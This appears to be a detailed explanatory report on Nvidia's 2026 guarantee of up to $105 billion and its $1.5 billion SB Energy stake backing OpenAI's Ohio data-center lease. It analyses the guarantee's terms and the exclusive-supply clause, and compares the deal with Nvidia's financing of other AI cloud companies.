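# Nvidia's exclusive chip supply and $1.5 billion SB Energy stake in the OpenAI Ohio deal

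## The companies, the site and the year of talks before the deal

On 17 August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, a developer of power plants and data centers owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, and guaranteed up to $105 billion of payments tied to a campus that SB Energy is developing in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, will lease the campus for 20 years. In exchange for Nvidia's backing, the campus will host only Nvidia computing equipment, with limited exceptions. The deal revived a dispute over circular financing, in which a supplier funds or lends its credit to customers or their backers, who then buy its products. Rooprai and Bautzer reported in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, denied that the term applied.

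### The four companies

Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which developers train and run most large AI models. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centers. That quarter's revenue exceeds the maximum of the Ohio guarantee, though only part of it is profit. Besides supplying chips, Nvidia's size also helps the project borrow, because lenders who would hesitate to rely on OpenAI's promise to pay are more willing to accept Nvidia's. Huang, who represented the deal publicly in August, resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia made its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive.

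OpenAI will rent the Ohio capacity. In its statement on the deal, OpenAI (2026) said it based the contract on its projected needs for training new models and serving users. It intends to pay the rent from revenue, cash flow and capital raised from investors, including SoftBank and Nvidia, which are also parties to the deal.

SB Energy is the landlord and will build, own and operate the data center. The company started in renewable energy and now develops large data center campuses together with the power plants that supply them, which is its main selling point while electricity is scarce. It had previously worked with OpenAI on a site in Milam County, Texas.

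SoftBank owns SB Energy, and the two have committed to building the new power generation for the Ohio campus. SoftBank is also heavily invested in the campus's tenant, OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests $500M in SoftBank's SB Energy unit* (2026) reported in January that SoftBank was OpenAI's largest investor and had agreed the previous March to lead a $40 billion funding round.

SoftBank owns SB Energy, which is the landlord, and part of OpenAI, which is the tenant. OpenAI also owns part of SB Energy. Nvidia, the chip supplier, already held shares in OpenAI when it agreed to buy into SB Energy, so it now has money in both the landlord and the tenant.

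### The campus at the former Portsmouth plant

The PORTS-Pike Technology Campus is named after the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant near Piketon, where the US government enriched uranium for decades. SB Energy plans to build partly on remediated plant grounds that the Department of Energy controls and partly on private land around them. *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reported in June that the company behind the project had applied about three weeks earlier for a state permit to build on the private land. By mid-November, the company had halved the project area in its application because of concerns about cultural sites (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*).

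A term sheet dated 18 November, which Pike County (2026) opened to public comment, still allows up to seventeen data center buildings and schedules construction to begin in 2026. County officials propose to exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in return for payments that would total $1.5 billion if SB Energy builds all seventeen. As of 18 November, the county and the developer had no definitive agreement.

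The planned capacity is 8 IT-gigawatts (IT-GW). One IT-GW is a gigawatt of power reaching the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Rooprai and Bautzer write that a gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes on average, so the computers alone would use as much electricity as about six million homes.

Many reports give 10 gigawatts for the same site, but that figure measures power generation rather than computing capacity. In its joint announcement with SB Energy, Nvidia (2026) stated that SB Energy and SoftBank will build at least 10 GW of new generation, resulting in 8 IT-GW of computing capacity, or 1.25 watts of generation for every watt that reaches a computer. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Nvidia, used both numbers in a single notice, with "up to 10 GW" in the headline and 8 IT-GW in the text. The 1.25 ratio also explains why some journalists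 have written of a first phase of roughly 5 gigawatts, while Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 IT-GW.

OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the total, in 2028, mostly through lines and equipment that the utility AEP already has in place. The rest needs new transmission lines and new power plants, including natural gas plants. SB Energy and SoftBank have committed at least $4.2 billion to the regional grid, and construction should run through 2032. OpenAI cautioned that development depends on the infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing being in place. The early capacity is therefore much more certain than the rest. Rooprai and Bautzer's sources thought local opposition was unlikely to cause delays, given state support and the promise of jobs, which OpenAI puts at 35,000 during construction and 2,500 afterwards.

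Accounts of the lease's length also differ. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gave 10 years, but 20 is better supported because it appears in the joint announcement, OpenAI's own statement and Kress's remarks on Nvidia's August results, which Jon Peddie Research reproduced.

### Why land, power and a building come before chips

Chips make up most of the cost of a large AI data center, but they go in last. A developer first has to acquire a site, secure enough electricity, and put up a building with the wiring and cooling the computers need. The industry calls this package land, power and shell (LPS), and it covers everything except the computers.

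LPS is slow to assemble. OpenAI signed in August 2026 for capacity that will begin to arrive in 2028, and an aging grid and resistance from residents worried about power prices and water make suitable sites scarce in much of the United States. LPS also outlasts the equipment installed in it. Nvidia expects the Ohio site to go through several generations of its equipment over the 20-year lease, so a chipmaker that secures the building has a good chance of selling into it more than once.

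OpenAI will start paying rent only as finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy has to spend heavily before it collects any. It will raise part of the money as equity, from owners who share in profits and losses, and borrow the rest. The split was still undecided when the deal was signed. People familiar with the matter told Rooprai and Bautzer that the equity might come from SoftBank directly and from a stock market listing of SB Energy, and the debt from project loans and possibly bonds.

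Lenders to such a project rely above all on the lease, because an empty data center in southern Ohio earns nothing and repayment depends on the tenant paying rent year after year. They judge the tenant's ability to pay largely by its credit rating. Rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay, and grades above a certain level are called investment grade. Many insurers and pension funds hold little debt rated below that level, so a borrower without an investment-grade rating finds fewer lenders and pays more interest. On $100 billion of debt, an extra percentage point of interest costs $1 billion a year.

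*Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a guarantee was under discussion because OpenAI has no investment-grade rating. A guarantee is a promise to pay a third party if someone else fails to meet an obligation. With Nvidia guaranteeing the rent, lenders can base their terms on Nvidia's credit and worry less about OpenAI's.

Nvidia described the problem in much the same way in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, an essay published with the deal. It argued that the largest cloud companies, which will remain most of its business, have the balance sheets and long contracts to secure LPS on their own, but that the leading AI laboratories are growing faster than their credit profiles can support. Nvidia has an interest in making this argument because it sells the chips, but the underlying constraint is familiar in property finance.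 Lenders have to judge OpenAI's finances into the late 2040s, and ChatGPT will be less than six years old for most of 2028, when the first rent falls due.

### From a letter of intent to a guarantee

Nvidia's support for OpenAI changed form twice in the eleven months before the Ohio deal. It began in September 2025 with a non-binding letter of intent, under which Nvidia was to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's infrastructure. In return, OpenAI was to use Nvidia's systems. In its results that November, Nvidia listed a strategic partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of them for OpenAI.

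The link between OpenAI and SB Energy dates from January 2026, seven months before Nvidia joined them. On 9 January OpenAI (2026) announced that it and SoftBank were each investing $500 million in SB Energy. The developer separately raised $800 million from the investment firm Ares in preferred equity, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares for payment. OpenAI chose SB Energy to build and operate the 1.2-gigawatt site in Milam County and signed a lease there, and SB Energy agreed to become a major customer of OpenAI's software.

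Nvidia never invested the $100 billion in the form first announced. By February 2026 Huang was saying that the figure was "never a commitment", according to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia instead bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares, about 3.5 percent of the company, in a $122 billion funding round that valued it at $852 billion. That was less than a third of the amount announced in September, which is a reason to read later headline figures with some care.

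On 26 July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee roughly $250 billion of financing so that OpenAI could lease the Ohio campus. The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026), which carried the Reuters account, gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The guarantee would have covered the lease and the debt for the data center but not the chips, for which the two companies were discussing separate financing of up to $350 billion. The whole project, including chips, would cost more than $500 billion. Reuters could not verify the report at the time, and neither company responded to its request for comment.

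Nvidia paid cash for its OpenAI shares, which can rise or fall in value. As a guarantor, it pays only if the tenant fails. A guarantee can therefore cover much larger sums than a share purchase, which helps explain how the talks could reach $250 billion a few months after Nvidia had settled on $30 billion in shares.

The Journal also reported that the Ohio lease would be a first step towards OpenAI controlling its own infrastructure, which it had been renting from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. (The Milam County lease was arguably the first step, though it is a fraction of the size.) The US government controls the power for the site, which Japan is funding under a trade deal, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had a say in who would get it. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google were also interested, and all three had spoken to Lutnick in the preceding weeks. At least Microsoft and Google could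 have taken on such a lease without relying on anyone else's credit.

Nvidia then cut the planned guarantee to less than $120 billion and limited it to the first half of the site, leaving the rest for later, according to another Journal report relayed by Patrizio (2026) in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. On 15 August, two days before the signing, the companies were discussing about $100 billion of credit support and a stake in SB Energy of up to $3 billion, according to *Nvidia weighs $3 bln in SB Energy for Ohio AI data center* (2026), an Investing.com summary of reporting by The Information. They settled on credit support of up to $105 billion and a $1.5 billion stake.

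Most of the reduction came from covering less of the campus. If Nvidia had spread the reported $250 billion evenly across 8 IT-GW, the first 4.25 would have accounted for about $133 billion. By that estimate, about $117 billion of the $145 billion cut reflects the smaller share of the campus covered, and about $28 billion reflects less coverage per gigawatt. Nvidia also kept an option on the remaining 3.75 IT-GW, so it could add back part of what it left out in August. The comparison is rough because the $250 billion figure came from anonymous sources and may have counted different obligations.

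Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Patrizio that Nvidia pulled back because the company had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far" and the risk to its balance sheet was making investors nervous. Howard said banks prefer to spread this kind of risk among several partners.

The August announcements cover the land, power and building shell but do not mention the $350 billion of chip financing. In the week before the signing, Nvidia launched financing platforms with six financial institutions, including BlackRock, to draw more than $500 billion of outside money into AI infrastructure. When they announced the Ohio deal, neither Nvidia nor OpenAI said whether any of that money would pay for the chips there.

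## What Nvidia signed: the stake, the guarantee and the exclusive supply

Most of what outsiders know about the contracts comes from two documents that Nvidia filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in August 2026. On 17 August, the day of the announcement, it filed an 8-K, the form listed companies use to report major events between their regular accounts. Nine days later it filed its quarterly report, or 10-Q, which sets out the terms again in Note 10 (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia attached a template of the guarantee as an exhibit, with many figures and some whole clauses blacked out. Both filings deal mainly with the guarantee, and Nvidia has published much less about the stake and the exclusive supply.

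### The $1.5 billion stake

Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy as a whole, so its return depends on the company's other sites and power plants as well as on Ohio. In the announcement, Nvidia described the money as support for SB Energy's growth and for Pike County. It did not state the size of its stake, the valuation, or any rights that came with the stake, such as a board seat. Without a valuation, outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia paid the market price or a higher one that helps the project.

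Nvidia's $1.5 billion stake cost it a little over two days' profit, based on the $59.7 billion it earned in the three months to 26 July. The investment is large for SB Energy, which raised $1.8 billion in January from OpenAI, SoftBank and Ares combined.

The stake also makes Nvidia a part owner of SB Energy, the landlord that would collect on Nvidia's guarantee if OpenAI defaulted. As a shareholder, Nvidia would get back a little of the benefit of any payment it made. The amount depends on the size of its share, which is undisclosed, but the effect is probably minor because the guarantee's cap is 70 times the stake.

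### Who promises what to whom

The contract is legally a residual value guarantee, a promise to cover the shortfall if an asset or lease is worth less than an agreed minimum. Dina (2026) compared its structure to that of a car lease in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*. If the renter abandons the lease, the owner rents out the asset again or sells it, and the guarantor covers only the remaining shortfall.

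The comparison works for the arithmetic but can mislead about timing. A guarantor of a car's residual value usually pays when the lease ends and the car sells for less than planned. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI defaults during a 20-year lease. Its guarantee expires when the lease ends, so if OpenAI has paid its rent, Nvidia owes nothing even if the buildings are then worthless.

Journalists disagreed on the day about what Nvidia had guaranteed. Dina said it was the value of the buildings, not OpenAI's rent, while State of AI ran the headline *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). The rent reading better explains when Nvidia pays, because only OpenAI's insolvency or failure to pay can start the process. Dina's reading better explains the amount, since Nvidia owes less if a new tenant or buyer takes the site. However, the agreed minimum applies to each lease rather than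 to the buildings. The 8-K refers to "the guaranteed minimum value of a lease", as quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026), a briefing for institutional investors.

Nvidia signs the guarantees with the landlords, which are affiliates of SB Energy. The tenant is an affiliate of OpenAI. Under the template Nvidia filed, the tenant's parent company separately guarantees everything the tenant owes under the lease, so SB Energy can claim against the tenant, its parent and Nvidia.

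Nvidia's guarantee is narrower than the parent's. It covers defined portions of the lease and power payments, but not the rest of the site's cost or the tenant's other obligations. The guaranteed minimum consists of data center, power and transmission costs. It includes power because an SB Energy affiliate will buy the campus's electricity under long contracts and commit to paying for grid upgrades, and those bills would continue if OpenAI left. Most of the new supply will come from natural gas, which accounts for at least 9.2 of the 10 gigawatts SB Energy and SoftBank plan to build, according to a February Department of Energy fact sheet cited by Universal Asset Owners.

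According to the background facts at the start of the template, the landlord agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. Lawyers write such statements partly to show that each side gave something in return for the other's promise, so the wording does not prove that SB Energy would have refused the lease without the guarantee. But it fits the earlier accounts of lenders unwilling to rely on OpenAI alone.

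### Nine phases, each of which has to be ready

Nvidia's exposure starts at zero and rises as SB Energy completes the first 4.25 IT-GW, which it will build in nine phases. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease it covers begins. Nvidia expects the first phase in its fiscal year 2029, which runs from the end of January 2028 to the end of January 2029. Nvidia wrote in its essay on the deal that the guarantee would take effect in stages between 2028 and 2030. Each lease runs 20 years, so the last of the guarantees could still be in force in 2050.

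Even after the guarantee for a phase takes effect, Nvidia owes no shortfall payment until the phase meets the ready-for-service conditions, which are the lease's requirements for a finished data center. If OpenAI collapsed while a building was half done, SB Energy would have to complete it to the lease's standard, as though the lease were still running with Nvidia as tenant, before it could claim the shortfall. If SB Energy decided that completing the building made no economic sense, it and Nvidia could agree to drop the phase, and the guarantee for it would end.

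This leaves much of the construction risk with SB Energy and its lenders, though perhaps not all of it, because the template also defines a payment for when a lease ends before the phase is ready. Nvidia blacked out the method for calculating it.

### From a missed payment to a payout

If OpenAI misses a rent payment, the template requires SB Energy to tell Nvidia, which may pay on OpenAI's behalf but does not have to. SB Energy cannot end the lease over the default until it has given that notice. The guarantee applies only if the rent is still unpaid after the deadlines pass, or if the tenant becomes insolvent. In either case, SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to use it.

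SB Energy then sends a formal notice, and Nvidia has a limited time to check the claim while it pays some of the costs falling due. Nvidia blacked out the length of this period. Before it ends, Nvidia can take over the lease (itself or through a company it names), have SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer for the property, or let the lease end. It can also postpone the choice for up to a year, as long as it keeps covering certain costs.

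If Nvidia or its nominee took over the lease, Nvidia would owe no shortfall payment, but the new tenant would need a use for a very large data center. Nvidia's existing commitments make this option more plausible. As of 26 July, it had $29 billion of commitments to rent cloud computing, mainly for its own research, and had signed about $20 billion of data center leases that it expected to pass on to third parties.

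Dina, working from the 8-K, described a fixed order in which SB Energy first tries to re-let the site at the same price, then tries to sell it, and only then turns to Nvidia. Nvidia has more say under the template, but Nvidia redacted the conditions for re-letting and for a sale, and those conditions may impose much the same order in practice.

While SB Energy claims on Nvidia's guarantee, it must also pursue the tenant's insurance against interrupted business and lost rent, and the guarantee from the tenant's parent. Every dollar it collects from these sources lowers the limit on what Nvidia can owe, and SB Energy must hand over to Nvidia any of this money that arrives after Nvidia has paid. Before claiming for the running costs of the lease and the power contracts, SB Energy must use up the tenant's security deposit and a reserve account for debt payments.

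Even when nothing has gone wrong, SB Energy and OpenAI need Nvidia's written consent to amend the lease or the power agreements. If they amended them without it, Nvidia would not be liable for the new terms. Without this clause, the landlord and tenant could agree to a higher rent, knowing that Nvidia guaranteed it.

### The payment rule

In the 8-K, Nvidia described its payment as generally equal to the gap between the guaranteed minimum value of a lease and what SB Energy recovers through a replacement lease or a sale. As a formula:

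payment = min( C, max( 0, G − R ) )

G is the guaranteed minimum for that lease at the time of the default. R is the amount SB Energy recovers by re-letting or selling. C is what remains of Nvidia's cap. If R is larger than G, the payment is zero.

As a hypothetical example, suppose all nine phases were equal. Each would have about 0.47 IT-GW of capacity and a guaranteed minimum of about $11.7 billion at the start. If that minimum fell to zero in equal steps over the 20-year lease and OpenAI defaulted after five years, the minimum for one phase would be about $8.75 billion at that point.

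| SB Energy recovers (illustrative) | Minimum less recovery | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | −$1.25 billion | nothing |
| $6 billion | $2.75 billion | $2.75 billion |
| $2 billion | $6.75 billion | $6.75 billion |
| nothing | $8.75 billion | $8.75 billion |

The leases on all nine phases depend on OpenAI, so its insolvency would probably affect them all at once. In the $6 billion case, nine phases of the same age would cost Nvidia about $25 billion.

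The formula in the template is blacked out, but the definitions around it suggest some of its parts. Proceeds from a sale count after transaction costs, up to a limit. There is also a discount rate, presumably for converting a new tenant's future rent into a single sum today. If so, rent of $700 million a year for the remaining 15 years would be worth about $6.8 billion at a rate of 6 percent and about $5.3 billion at 10 percent. In the example above, using the higher rate would raise Nvidia's bill for one phase from about $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion. The template also defines a rate of return on SB Energy's own investment, but no clause that Nvidia left legible uses the term, so the hidden terms may also take the landlord's profit into account.

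The $105 billion cap applies to all the guarantees for the first 4.25 IT-GW together, limiting what Nvidia calls its "aggregate payment obligation" (Fortune, 2026). If Nvidia paid $20 billion on some phases, it could owe at most $85 billion on the others. When the 8-K came out, State of AI noted that Nvidia had not made clear whether the cap applied before or after SB Energy's recoveries. The template suggests that it applies after them, because it limits the shortfall payment itself. Since recoveries cannot be negative, Nvidia's shortfall payment on a phase cannot exceed that phase's guaranteed minimum, so the cap in effect limits the sum of the minimums. Certain running costs that Nvidia pays do not count against the limit on an individual guarantee, but Nvidia blacked out which ones.

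For now the guarantee is an off-balance-sheet commitment, which means Nvidia discloses it in the notes to its accounts but doesn't record a liability. The accounts in the 10-Q run to 26 July, three weeks before the signing, but Nvidia included the new guarantee in its table of maximum exposure. The guarantee accounts for $105 billion of the $108.5 billion total, and guarantees for smaller AI cloud companies make up the rest.

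### How the guarantee shrinks and how it can end early

Nvidia expects the amount it could owe on each phase to fall over the 20-year lease as OpenAI pays rent. The pace is not public because Nvidia left the schedule of guaranteed minimums out of the exhibit. If equal phases opened at even intervals over two years and Nvidia's exposure on each fell by the same amount every year, its total exposure would peak at about $100 billion when the last phase opened in 2030 and fall to half the original amount by about 2039. If the exposure instead fell slowly at first, like the balance of an ordinary mortgage, Nvidia would still carry most of it well into the 2040s.

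State of AI considered the missing schedule the most important gap in the 8-K because the $105 billion cap describes only the worst case. Two guarantees with the same cap could have very different expected costs if the minimums fell quickly in one and slowly in the other.

The guarantee on a lease can also end long before its 20 years are up. The most discussed trigger is OpenAI "achieving a satisfactory credit rating", in the words of the 8-K, after which lenders could rely on OpenAI directly. State of AI concluded from this clause that the guarantee is mainly a substitute for the credit rating OpenAI lacks, and only secondarily a bet on the value of the property. The structure supports that conclusion, because there would be no reason for a guarantee of the buildings' value to end when the tenant's finances improve.

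The required rating is unknown. In August, Universal Asset Owners told its readers to wait for the full contract, which would show both the rating and the guaranteed minimums. Nvidia withheld both from the template it filed. A requirement at the bottom of investment grade would release Nvidia much sooner than one several steps higher.

OpenAI does not necessarily need a credit rating to free Nvidia from the guarantee. Under the template in the 10-Q, the tenant or its parent can instead provide a bank guarantee, letter of credit or surety bond from an institution with a sufficient rating. The guarantee also ends if OpenAI leaves and SB Energy finds a replacement tenant with a good enough rating, or if OpenAI terminates the lease in accordance with its terms. That last provision suggests that OpenAI has some way out of the 20-year lease, or at least that the lawyers allowed for one. Neither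 company has published the conditions or any exit fee, which would determine how well SB Energy and its lenders fared. Three further grounds for ending the guarantee are redacted.

### OpenAI's promise to reimburse Nvidia

OpenAI has agreed to "reimburse and indemnify NVIDIA for any and all amounts actually paid", according to the 8-K, so on paper Nvidia is only advancing money that OpenAI will owe it. But State of AI pointed out that Nvidia pays only when OpenAI is insolvent or has stopped paying rent, which is when OpenAI is least able to reimburse it.

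A guarantor who pays someone else's debt can normally take over the creditor's claim against the debtor. Under the template, Nvidia agreed to postpone any such claim, and it must pass to SB Energy any money it receives from OpenAI before it has paid the shortfall in full. Nvidia may seek repayment only from the tenant and the tenant's parent, not from SB Energy or the property.

### The option on the rest of the campus

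Nvidia has the option to provide more credit support, in phases, for the remaining 3.75 IT-GW, which it rounds up to 3.8 in its filings. SB Energy cannot demand this support, even if lenders insist on it, so Nvidia can wait to see how OpenAI's finances and the first buildings turn out before deciding.

The published terms give no dollar figure for the option. The current $105 billion cap works out to $24.7 billion per IT-GW. At that rate, the remaining capacity would add about $93 billion, for a total of about $198 billion. The guarantee for the second half could be smaller if OpenAI had a credit rating by then, or larger if construction costs rose. The current cap covers only Nvidia's initial commitment, so any new guarantees would raise it.

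### The exclusive supply

In Note 10, Nvidia wrote that the site would host only its AI infrastructure, with limited exceptions, "in exchange for the guarantees". The $1.5 billion investment was part of the same announcement as the exclusivity, but no published clause makes either depend on the other. The new equity may well have made the terms easier for SB Energy to accept.

In the template, the parties agree that the premises will use only Nvidia's reference architecture, its standard design for AI computing systems, for at least 20 years from the start of the lease. Nvidia expects OpenAI to install a complete platform that includes Nvidia's central processors, networking equipment and infrastructure software as well as its graphics processors.

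The template has signature lines only for Nvidia and the landlord, so the promise in it is SB Energy's. OpenAI's own commitment to use Nvidia equipment is presumably in the lease or in a separate letter agreement, which the template mentions but Nvidia did not file with it. Because the restriction binds the landlord for 20 years, it would also appear to apply to any tenant that replaced OpenAI. That could make a replacement harder to find, since some of the companies able to fill such a campus use their own chips.

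Accounts differ on how much of the campus the exclusivity covers. Nvidia referred to "the site" in the 10-Q and to the whole campus in its announcement. Dina, citing the Wall Street Journal, limited it to the first half. The contract better supports the narrower version, because the clause in the template applies to the premises under a guaranteed lease, and Nvidia has so far guaranteed leases for only 4.25 IT-GW. Nvidia's essay also supports it, describing an extension of the arrangement as the way to secure the remaining 3.75 IT-GW. The unpublished letter agreement might still cover the whole campus. If it doesn't, the second half is open to other suppliers until Nvidia takes up its option.

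It is also unclear whether the exclusivity would survive if the guarantee ended early. If OpenAI earned a satisfactory rating in 2032, Nvidia's obligations would end, but the clause provides for exclusive use for at least 20 years from the start of each lease. Taken literally, the clause would let Nvidia keep the exclusivity after it no longer carried the risk it had accepted in exchange. But the clause is part of the guarantee, so a court might hold that the two ended together. The text after the clause may settle the question, but Nvidia blacked it out.

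Nvidia has not explained the "limited exceptions" either. An exception for a few test machines would hardly matter, but one that allowed OpenAI to install chips of its own design could greatly weaken the clause. The published terms also do not require OpenAI to buy a set number of chips or to replace them on any schedule. They restrict what can go into the buildings, but the size of the orders depends on how much computing OpenAI wants and can pay for.

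### What one generation of hardware would be worth to Nvidia

Nvidia estimates that each generation of its equipment at the site could include about 1.5 million graphics processors and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. With 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity, that is roughly $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt.

In the same essay, Nvidia put its total opportunity with OpenAI through 2030 at roughly $600 billion, for about 16 gigawatts if it extends the Ohio arrangement. That is $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or about $159 billion for the first 4.25, near the bottom of Nvidia's range. The wording is unclear, and the $600 billion may cover only the 12 gigawatts that OpenAI has already committed to or planned. But that would imply $50 billion per gigawatt and $213 billion for the site, more than Nvidia's upper estimate, so 16 is more likely the basis. Both estimates come from Nvidia,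 so their agreement shows only that the company's numbers are consistent with one another.

The revenue works out at $100,000 to $133,000 per graphics processor, including its share of the networking and other equipment. The price could change a lot by the time Nvidia ships the first systems, since the earliest buildings open in 2028.

The $1.5 billion stake is less than 1 percent of the $170 billion in revenue that one generation of chips would bring in, and the $105 billion cap on the guarantee is about 62 percent. Gross profit is a better comparison, because Nvidia has to pay to make the chips. In the quarter to 26 July, it kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. At that margin, one generation would yield $112 billion to $150 billion in gross profit, so even the low estimate is slightly above the most Nvidia could lose on the guarantee. Four generations over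 the 20 years, at $170 billion each, would bring in $680 billion in revenue, but nobody has committed to buying even the second.

These sums suggest why Nvidia found the terms attractive. It would sell most of the first generation of chips by about 2030, when the guarantee is near its peak, and the amount at risk should then decline. However, the sums do not measure what Nvidia gains from the deal, since OpenAI might have bought many of the same chips for another site.

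That reasoning assumes that someone else pays for the chips in cash. The template allows for another arrangement, with a section on equipment in the buildings that belongs to Nvidia or its affiliates. SB Energy gives up any claim to that equipment, and Nvidia may enter the premises to inspect, repossess or sell it. The section may be a precaution, since Nvidia has not announced any plan to own or lease out computers in Ohio. If it did supply them that way, it would collect its money over years from OpenAI, whose rent it has guaranteed.

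## Other deals in which chipmakers finance the buyers of their chips

The Ohio deal is the largest of a growing number of arrangements in which Nvidia and its competitors help customers pay for AI computing. Most are vendor financing, in which a seller uses a loan, guarantee or investment to help a customer buy its goods. They differ mainly in what has to go wrong before the seller loses money. A guarantor pays if the customer defaults, while a company that has promised to rent spare capacity pays if nobody else rents it. A company that has signed a lease in its own name owes the rent unless it finds someone to take over the lease.

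The mildest form of chipmaker financing is extra time to pay. Nvidia's customers usually pay shortly after delivery, but Nvidia disclosed in its August quarterly report that it gives some investment-grade buyers between 90 days and a year. Customers' unpaid bills rose from $38.5 billion to $63.1 billion in the six months to 26 July, partly because sales were growing. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress linked these longer terms to an increase in the average collection time, to 60 days. Buyers with good credit could borrow the money elsewhere, whereas Nvidia's larger commitments mostly help companies that would find borrowing difficult or expensive.

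### Guaranteeing an AI cloud's rent

Many of those companies are AI clouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, which rent out AI computing and are smaller than the largest cloud providers. Kress expected the AI clouds that work with Nvidia to end 2026 with 8 gigawatts installed, up from about 3 a year earlier. They need buildings and power to grow that fast, but landlords are wary of signing long leases with young companies.

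The best-documented guarantee is for Nscale, a company founded in London two years ago. According to the filing for Nscale's planned stock market listing, Nvidia guaranteed the lease on a Texas data center for up to $860.3 million. In return, Nvidia received warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares at a set price, and the protection of an escrow account, where a third party holds cash until certain conditions are met. Nvidia's report for the quarter to October 2025 almost certainly describes the same guarantee, though it doesn't name the partner. The partner had put $470 million in escrow, and Nvidia's exposure was to fall over five years as the partner paid its landlord.

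If Nscale had defaulted at the start, the landlord could have claimed up to $860 million from Nvidia. The $470 million of Nscale's cash held in escrow would have covered part of that, leaving Nvidia to pay $390 million. If Nvidia's exposure fell evenly over the five years and the escrow stayed in place, the escrow would cover all of the remaining exposure after a little over two years. Nvidia's compensation for the guarantee includes warrants, which would earn it a profit if Nscale's shares rose.

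Nvidia has also invested in Nscale, which had raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion, The Information reported earlier this year. By September Nscale was in talks to raise up to $3.5 billion more before its listing, about $2 billion of it from Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *AI cloud firm Nscale seeking $3.5B in pre-IPO financing* (2026). Park, writing for Forkast, described the round as already closing. If it closed on the terms The Next Web reported, Nvidia put more than twice as much cash into Nscale as it had risked on the Texas lease.

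Nscale told investors in September that its contracts totaled about $103 billion, roughly double the total a month earlier. Most of the increase came from a $45 billion deal with Anthropic that Microsoft and Google had both turned down. Documents that Goldman Sachs prepared for an earlier fundraising put Nscale's expected revenue at $1.5 billion for 2026 and $30 billion for 2027, assuming that it completed a large acquisition or project then under way. A landlord relying on forecasts like these has good reason to want another company to co-sign the lease.

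The lease guarantee does not cover the computers, which Nscale has to finance separately. For its campus in Ward County, Texas, Nscale arranged an investment-grade loan of up to $1.85 billion for Nvidia systems and related equipment supporting about 275 megawatts. (This may be the site with the guaranteed lease, but that is not clear from Nscale's announcement of the loan.) The loan would cover only part of the equipment. Kress put Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt at $25 billion for its Blackwell systems and $40 billion for the newer Vera Rubin systems. At those rates, 275 megawatts would cost between $6.9 billion and $11 billion.

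As of 26 July Nvidia had $3.5 billion of such guarantees for AI clouds, running for five to seven years, with $712 million in escrow. The escrow covered about a fifth of the total, so on average the other partners seem to have put up much less cash than Nscale. Nvidia accounts for the guarantees as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else pays, and reported that their fair value was not significant. In effect, Nvidia estimates that the partners are unlikely to default, or that it would lose little if they did.

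International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reported in November that Nvidia's maximum exposure on all its guarantees had risen by $9.5 billion in a quarter. Ohio still accounted for $105 billion of that exposure, while the rest had almost quadrupled to about $13 billion.

### Credit support for a second AI lab

On the August call, Kress said Nvidia would also provide "selective credit enhancement" for nearly 2 gigawatts of computing for a second frontier AI lab, which had already secured substantial Nvidia capacity without help. She did not name the lab, the landlord or the amount of credit support.

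At the Ohio rate of $24.7 billion per gigawatt, support for 2 gigawatts would total almost $50 billion. The $9.5 billion increase that Nvidia disclosed in November is about a fifth of that, even if all of it was for the second lab. Nvidia may have signed only some of the contracts by then, or it may be covering a smaller part of the lab's costs. The word "selective" fits the second explanation a little better, though it could equally describe Nvidia's choice of customers.

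### Promising to rent what nobody else wants

An AI cloud also risks paying rent on a data center it can't fill. Nvidia covers some of that risk with take-or-pay commitments, which require Nvidia to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

An early example is Nvidia's agreement with CoreWeave, a buyer of its chips, announced in September 2025 with an initial value of $6.3 billion. Until April 2032, Nvidia must buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave doesn't sell to other customers. In January 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of CoreWeave's shares.

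In newer agreements, Nvidia can also receive a share of the cloud company's revenue. The cloud company first buys Nvidia's equipment. Nvidia then commits to pay for part of the data center's capacity, which gives lenders a minimum income to rely on. The commitment shrinks as outside customers or Nvidia's own researchers use the capacity. If revenue rises above the minimum and certain other conditions are met, Nvidia receives a share of the excess. Nvidia reported $36 billion of these agreements, which it calls AI cloud agreements, as of 26 July. That figure is separate from the capacity it rents mainly for its own research. Its payments under the agreements could reach $6 billion in the fiscal year that begins in February 2027 and $8 billion in the year after, before declining.

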